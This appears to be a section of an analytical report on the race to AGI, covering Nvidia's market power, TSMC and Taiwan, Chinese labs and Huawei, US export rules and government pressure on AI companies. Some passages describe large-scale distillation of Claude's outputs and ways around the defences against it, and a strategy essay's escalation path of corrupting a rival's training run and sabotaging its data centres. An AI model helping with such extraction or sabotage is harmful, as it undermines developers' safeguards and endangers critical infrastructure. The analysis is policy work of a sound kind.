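### Chips that compete with Nvidia's

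Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 in sales after production costs, so a hyperscaler that buys tens of billions of dollars of chips can save a lot by designing its own, even after paying a company such as Broadcom to help.

Google has gone furthest with its own chips. Epoch estimates that its TPUs made up about a fifth of the AI compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia was still well ahead in mid-2026, when its Blackwell chips alone provided half of the world's peak computing power and its older chips added to that.

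Broadcom may be narrowing the gap. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it gained about 8.4 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, and the 2 million that Broadcom shipped were almost a quarter of that.

Amazon still buys Nvidia's chips in large numbers as it expands Trainium. While chips are scarce, a hyperscaler can use every chip it can get, so its own chips mostly add to its Nvidia purchases rather than replace them. Custom chips will be a bigger threat to Nvidia when supply catches up with demand. In November, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against them, and Kress largely avoided the question.

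TSMC makes Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia as well as Nvidia's chips, so these alternatives to Nvidia don't make TSMC easier to replace. Most AI chips also need memory from the same three companies. Nvidia's $390 billion of advance purchases could therefore hold back its rivals by leaving them less memory and packaging capacity.

### Jensen Huang, China and the White House

In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang said Nvidia could 'be of great service' to China*. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, acknowledged an affair with her. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

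Huang resigned on 12 November. The board said it did not intend to take him back, then reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump publicly called for his return. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report, quotes Trump saying the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% that day.

The allegations remain unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether Alice Huang was a spy. According to Trump, Blanche also confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang. The Justice Department is criminally investigating possible export violations at Megaspeed, and the Commerce Department has put the company on a list that will probably stop American firms from selling to it.

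At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any, and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information.

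Huang's testimony did expose weak supervision. He told senators that Megaspeed hadn't seemed to want Nvidia to inspect all of its boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped sales to it. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer post.

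### How much power one supplier has

Nvidia's power depends on the chip shortage. If it refused to supply a laboratory today, it could sell the same chips to another buyer almost immediately. In a glut, the laboratory would have the stronger bargaining position. Hyperscalers provided 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue last quarter, and the largest of them are also developing replacements for its products.

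Some laboratories would suffer more than others. Google can train Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic has ordered more TPUs than any other chip. OpenAI depends more on Nvidia. Its existing and planned commitments cover about 12 GW of Nvidia systems, over six times the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and guaranteed its leases, so Nvidia would lose money by harming it. Nvidia could probably change the gap between laboratories by months, but it couldn't decide which one reaches AGI first.

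TSMC could do more damage, since it makes chips for nearly all the laboratories. However, using a stoppage to favour one laboratory would scare its other customers and give them and their governments a reason to pay for new factories at Samsung or Intel. ASML has even less freedom. It has never sold an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it to.

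Nvidia is also subject to US government policy. Huang told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He has lobbied for sales to China but accepts that Washington sets the policy. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that during the 11 days between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his return, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping some chips to China that it had permission to sell.

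A president who fears a stock-market crash may hesitate to punish a company as large as Nvidia, even when he has the legal power to do so. Trump admitted that falling share prices had probably influenced his thinking about Huang.

### Taiwan and Arizona

China claims Taiwan as its territory and could try to blockade it. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could shut down TSMC's factories even if China never attacked them.

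Existing data centres would keep running, but their owners would struggle to expand. If the world's AI compute stopped growing for a year instead of growing 2.6-fold, the total at the end of that year would be less than 40% of what it would otherwise have been. Among the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic would suffer most because so many of their contracts are for chips that TSMC hasn't made yet. Chinese developers would lose less new hardware, since export controls already keep most of it from them.

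TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Even with its experience, the company took four and a half years to go from announcing its first factory there, in May 2020, to starting volume production at the end of 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made at the site.

Wafers made in Arizona still need packaging and memory before they become finished chips. Most packaging happens in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona that should start production in 2028. TSMC expects about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in Arizona once it finishes all its planned factories there. That capacity would keep some chips coming during a blockade of Taiwan, but far too few for all the leading laboratories to keep growing at their present pace.

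### Shortages of memory and electricity

Memory became so expensive in 2026 that even Nvidia had to give up some profit. It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027. On revenue of $130 billion, that would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion. Nvidia has been filling old orders at the agreed prices but plans to charge more from February.

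Customers who need new chips will therefore pay more, whichever designer they choose, because TPUs and Trainium also use high-bandwidth memory. Google can afford the higher prices more easily than OpenAI, which is already losing money. The shortage favours companies that bought early, because chips that are already running don't become more expensive to own.

Electricity is harder to buy in advance because somebody has to build power stations and grid connections near the data centre. Nvidia estimates that the first 4.25 GW of the Ohio campus could support about 1.5 million of its GPUs, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. To supply the campus, SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 GW of new generation and spend $4.2 billion on the grid. Opposition from residents worried about their electricity bills and water supply can delay such projects.

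More efficient chips help, but perhaps less than Nvidia suggests. Nvidia claims its Rubin systems process 30 times as much per megawatt as the best Blackwell systems, while Epoch estimates a gain of about 2.2 times for agents. Epoch's figure isn't per megawatt, but the gap is so large that Nvidia's figure probably reflects an unusually favourable case.

Companies with working data centres can replace old chips with more efficient ones and get more computing from the same power supply. Those that need new sites may have to wait years. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts at the Ohio campus in 2028, so the campus won't help it reach AGI before then.

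## China's laboratories, chipmakers and state

Chinese laboratories have far less compute than American ones, largely because US export controls keep the best chips and chipmaking tools out of the country. Even so, their best models trail American models by roughly half a year. Whether China could reach AGI first depends partly on how its laboratories stay so close, because a laboratory that keeps up by copying the leader can't easily overtake it.

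### The main developers

Several of China's leading developers are large companies with other businesses. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes the Seed models and runs a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users. The phone maker Xiaomi makes the MiMo models. The best-known start-ups are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Most of these companies release open-weight models.

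Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within hours, it became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country.

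Moonshot claims that K3 is comparable to the best American models, but a joint US-UK government assessment found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest of them. Both could be right, because Arena's users vote for the answer they prefer, whereas a hacking test measures whether a model can complete a difficult task.

ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview scored 1,464 on Arena's general leaderboard in March 2026, compared with 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web (2026) reports this as a 2.7% gap, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. On a standard Elo scale, which Arena's scores resemble, a 39-point lead means users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time.

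### How far behind they are

Other measures express the gap as the number of months since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now.

| Measure | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since 2023 | Chinese | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | Open-weight, from any country | 4 months on average |
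| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Chinese open-weight | 4 to 7 months |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Chinese | About 6.5 months |

The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For most of 2025 the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months, so the Chinese models have been catching up.

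All these figures may be too low, because American laboratories often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's average for this reason, which would make the real gap about nine months.

### The Institute for Progress calculation

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated the gap from its causes. As ChinaTalk explains, the calculation has three steps:

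1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
2. Judging by how models' abilities have risen with compute in the past, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this on limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

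That leaves a lead of 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If all four are worth the same amount of time, each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Distillation would then help a Chinese laboratory about as much as quadrupling its compute.

The estimate can tolerate large errors in the first two steps. If the American advantage were only eightfold, the lead before distillation would still be almost ten months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the 16-fold figure to the two countries as a whole, probably mistakenly, since America's share of the world's AI compute is only about seven times China's. A sevenfold advantage would give a lead of about nine months.

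The third step is weaker. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's best model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But DeepSeek could see everything its own model produced. A company copying Claude sees less of Claude's reasoning and is trying to improve a model already close to the frontier.

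However, followers have other ways to save time. ChinaTalk says that by waiting a few months, they can buy training data and practice environments for much less than the leaders paid, and that they hear which research ideas worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of reasoning models, which several laboratories built within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch still thinks these benefits from the leaders' work are probably too small to close the whole gap.

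IFP's result is close to the lag that Epoch measured directly, but this supports the calculation only modestly, because the evidence on distillation is so limited that quite different values would also fit it. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, similarly estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation.

### Accusations of copying, and the replies

In September 2026 Anthropic accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, mostly on software engineering and long tasks, and said Xiaomi had collected customers' coding sessions. In February it had accused MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, of collecting about 13 million exchanges.

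US officials also accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to make Kimi K3 and of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called these accusations entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) instead defends distillation as a technique widely accepted in the industry.

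Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't check its message counts. But it is giving up revenue by blocking the accounts, which makes the accusations more credible. The number of messages doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved, and Chinese companies also buy access to Claude for ordinary work.

Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning gives little protection in coding, because a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

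If IFP is right and the defences against distillation work, Chinese models should go from about six months behind towards 13. If they stay about six months behind, either distillation mattered less than IFP thought or the copying has continued.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and tightening export controls. IFP calculates that ending distillation alone would produce a lead of only about 12 months, and that a 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much compute as the Chinese laboratories have.

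Dependence on American models would also limit what China could gain from an American slowdown. If American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have nothing newer to copy during that time. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down would threaten the American lead less than many people think. But Chinese laboratories would keep training models on their own chips, so a long enough pause could still let them overtake the American laboratories.

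### Why Huawei can't replace Nvidia soon

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend. Its Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

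SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures most of the new Ascend processors. It can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so it prints fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and causes more errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

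A single defect can ruin a processor, so larger processors fail more often. If defects fall at random, the share that works is:

e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch assumes in one example that 70% of SMIC's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect rate, 18% of processors the size of those in Huawei's previous AI chip (about 665 mm²) would work, compared with 35% of processors the size of those in the Ascend 950 (about 400 mm²). The smaller processors would give Huawei about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer.

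In the short term, memory limits production even more. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory. About 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total will use slower memory, which suits some parts of inference but not others.

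The main problem should change by 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's advantage in total computing power would be the product of two smaller advantages:

- 2026: 73 times the usable memory × 2.7 times the computing power per gigabyte = about 200
- 2028: 11 times the usable memory × 9 times the computing power per gigabyte = about 100

Nvidia's chips will pull further ahead while China catches up in memory. Epoch estimates that, even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei's 2030 output would have the computing power of 12 million to 18 million Nvidia H100s, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

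Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. But data slows down when it travels between distant parts of such a large system, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of the slowdown.

Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The software could improve as Chinese laboratories use more Ascend chips and report problems. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

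Two advances could help Huawei after 2030. It plans to stack layers of processor circuits, first in phones and then, in 2030, in its AI chips. China has also built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip, and commercial production may not start until around 2030, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*. Neither is likely to matter if someone builds AGI in the next few years.

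### Rented and smuggled computing

Chinese companies can legally use better chips than Huawei's by renting them abroad. American rules stop Nvidia from sending its best chips to China, but a data-centre company in Singapore or Malaysia can buy them and rent them to a Chinese customer. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models this way.

IFP expects China's usable AI compute, including rented chips, to reach the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later. Rented compute is the fastest-growing part. But the total would grow only 1.9-fold in 2027, while the world's stock has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year, so China's share would shrink if that pace continued.

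An earlier estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* was 2.7 million H100 equivalents. A colleague checked it by estimating how much compute China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. The second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, so the close match is only limited evidence that the first is right.

Smuggling is harder to measure, and the top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. Companies also get restricted parts for Chinese chips. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through another company. Smuggled memory may help Huawei too, but Epoch considers it implausible that the company could smuggle enough to reach even 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei would need to smuggle ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it, at a cost of more than $40 billion.

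Rented chips also leave Chinese laboratories open to pressure from Washington. The United States could change its rules to ban these rentals, and a laboratory could then lose access to its best machines in the middle of a project. Smuggled chips are safer from this once they are in China, although their owners can't rely on Nvidia for repairs.

### Electricity, engineers and open models

China can build and power data centres quickly. Heffernan, a market-news writer, reports that China had more than 24 GW of data-centre capacity by late 2026, compared with about 56 GW in the United States. Electricity costs about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, while American industry pays 9.64 cents on average.

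Cheap electricity doesn't make up for China's lack of chips. The country has more than 40% as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only about a seventh as much AI compute. If a $40,000 Nvidia chip and its cooling used 2 kilowatts all year, China's lower electricity price would save only about $800. China's faster construction would be much more valuable if the country could get enough chips, since American companies sometimes wait years for a grid connection.

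China also has many of the people it needs. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Many of them work in America, so the figure overstates China's advantage, but more are now staying in China. Noahpinion, an economics blog, warns that the Trump administration could weaken America's lead by driving Chinese researchers away.

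Chinese open-weight models are popular because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them. They are often the most used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between many companies' models, but this popularity brings in little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so the Chinese companies can afford far fewer experiments.

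The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models let China's factories use AI without the best chips, and that the factories then produce data nobody else has. This could give China a lead in robots and industrial software even if American export controls succeed. The data would help most in reaching AGI if the definition includes physical skill, as Metaculus's does.

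Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans exaggerate advantages like these because they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful abilities. The electricity figures support her argument. She is less convincing about engineers, because those at DeepSeek and Moonshot have already built strong models.

### What the state controls

The Chinese government plans where data centres go. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which includes eight hubs and ten large clusters that use land and energy in the west to serve the crowded east. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites official figures that the country had 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025. That would equal about 800,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

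The government also pushes companies towards Chinese chips, accepting slower progress for now to make China less dependent on America. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. This guarantees customers for Huawei and should improve its software, but it makes training harder for any laboratory that depends on those data centres.

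China's state funding is large by most standards but small compared with American companies' spending. The third phase of the country's main chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has about $47.5 billion to invest over many years. Alphabet spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026.

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register most public chatbots with the government before releasing them. The chatbots' answers must respect "core socialist values". These rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, so a laboratory could build AGI privately without this approval.

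The Communist Party can also influence companies from inside. Chinese law requires companies to let party members form organisations at work. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such arrangements would make it difficult for a Chinese laboratory to refuse the government access to an AGI, even one the government had not paid for.

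### Whether China is aiming for AGI

Many analysts think China's leaders care more about using AI throughout the economy than about building AGI first. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a background brief from Singapore, says Chinese policy treats AI as general-purpose infrastructure meant to raise productivity as growth slows. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and public services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The programme's official targets are for adoption, and its 2025 plan calls for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

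Others see a race for the most powerful systems. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as central to its competition with the United States and is using every means to catch up, including smuggling. China's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company is trying to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence.

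The published plans and budgets fit the first view better, while the companies' statements fit the second. Both views can be right, because the state can promote ordinary uses of AI while private laboratories pursue AGI. A secret state programme is also possible, but it would need a large share of the country's scarce chips, and the laboratories and cloud companies that lost them would notice.

The government could change its priorities and put most of those chips into one project, but even all of them might not match OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI's compute tripled in 2026, in line with its spending, it would have about 5.2 million H100e by the end of the year, more than IFP's figure of 4.6 million for all of China. A national project would also have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers, and combine several kinds of chips, many of them in other countries.

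At a conference on AGI in Beijing, scientists from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups said there was a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake leaders such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind within three to five years, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. One speaker thought even that estimate might be too optimistic.

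## The United States government and other states

No government is known to be close to building AGI with its own researchers and machines. But most of the leading laboratories are American companies, so the United States government could control the first AGI without building it.

### Public supercomputers and private fleets

The US Department of Energy runs the country's most powerful public computers. One of them, El Capitan in California, topped the TOP500 list of supercomputers at the end of 2025. Scientists use it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The table uses Epoch's conversion and the chips' published speeds to compare public machines with the 1.74 million H100e OpenAI was using at the time.

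| Machine | Government | AI chips | H100e | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | United States | 44,544 AMD | 44,000 | 2.5% |
| JUPITER | Germany and the EU | About 24,000 Nvidia | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Solstice (planned) | United States | 100,000 Nvidia | 230,000 | 13% |

Solstice is part of the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to connect the department's 17 national laboratories and use AI on their scientific data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to take part. The department therefore looks more like a customer and partner of these companies than a competitor.

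To catch up, the government would need many more chips, and Nvidia expects them to stay scarce until at least 2028. Taking control of a company that already has chips and a good model would be much quicker.

### Chip sales to China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips. In 2026 it loosened the rules on China, then tightened them.

In January BIS stopped refusing licences by default for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and began to judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what the company sold for use in America or take production capacity away from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed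 through the country.

BIS approved almost 880,000 chips in all, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. If they were all H200s, they would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. More than 30% were for companies that the Pentagon has accused of aiding China's military. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of these companies when it got permission to buy 150,000 chips. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

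Far fewer chips reached China. In July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was also limiting imports, because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips. It required import licences and made buyers keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

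About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China when Nvidia stopped its shipments in November. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, which would be only $4,000 for each waiting chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of its sales of these chips or the 600,000 figure is too high.

### The November rule on rented chips

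A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the foreign rentals that Chinese laboratories rely on. It requires an American licence for large rentals at data centres anywhere in the world that use the controlled chips.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold equals:

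12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s

The limit of 750 GPUs is far too low for training a frontier model; OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres as one, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work between sites. But chips used only to recommend products or content are exempt, which should help companies such as ByteDance.

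The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, may need a licence to start renting its existing chips to a Chinese laboratory, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to new chips.

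BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Amazon can therefore expand in Singapore more easily than a local competitor.

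A court might overturn part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that export law didn't cover renting out computing power, and that it had asked Congress for a new law to change that. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. The administration was also divided. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

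If the rule survives and BIS can enforce it, China could lose access to a lot of computing. ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips provided a third of the computing China could use to train its most advanced models.

### Pressure on companies at home

The Pentagon is a small customer for the laboratories. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

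In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation.

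Losing government work did little harm to Anthropic, whose revenue kept growing quickly. The greater threat was to its computing. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors. Anthropic would have lost most of its chips if he had enforced this, but lawyers doubted that he had the power to.

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies fill government orders before others. The government could use it to get Nvidia's chips ahead of other customers. It is less clear that the act could force a laboratory to hand over a model or remove its safeguards. President Biden issued an order under the act in 2023 that required developers to report on their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

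The government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A 10% stake in OpenAI would cost about $130 billion at its latest valuation, so Congress would almost certainly have to provide the money.

Informal pressure may be the quickest method. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang soon after Trump publicly asked for him back, although no law required it to.

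### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after his preferred term for AI. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, hire independent auditors and set up independent committees to oversee this work. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

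Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

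The Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy and has no regulatory powers. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them. It adopted its charter in mid-October, so the report should be ready around mid-February 2027. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and whether the government can respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

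On 3 December the Force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should also have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee should have met to review compliance.

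Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but there is no penalty if it hasn't. The government is also unlikely to make a leading laboratory wait. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make the dangers easier to deal with.

### Talks with China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. If an AI agent attacked a power grid, for example, one government could ask the other whether the attack was deliberate. The details were still unsettled when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

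Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the United States and China also agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency was vaguer, reporting only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said the countries would create joint safety mechanisms, but he also told the summit that America opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

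None of this limits the size of the models either country may train or the number of chips it may use. Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The argument for one national project

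Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a start-up's chief executive shouldn't control a decisive military technology. He expected the laboratories to work with the government much as defence contractors do, and the core researchers to move to a secure site.

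In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, which would let AI orders go ahead of almost all others.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. China's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy, so an American crash programme to reach AGI first could start a race.

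A national project could also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's laboratory, expect a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to fear for its survival. It might start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then use cyberattacks to disable the data centre's power or cooling. If those failed, it might bomb the site. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

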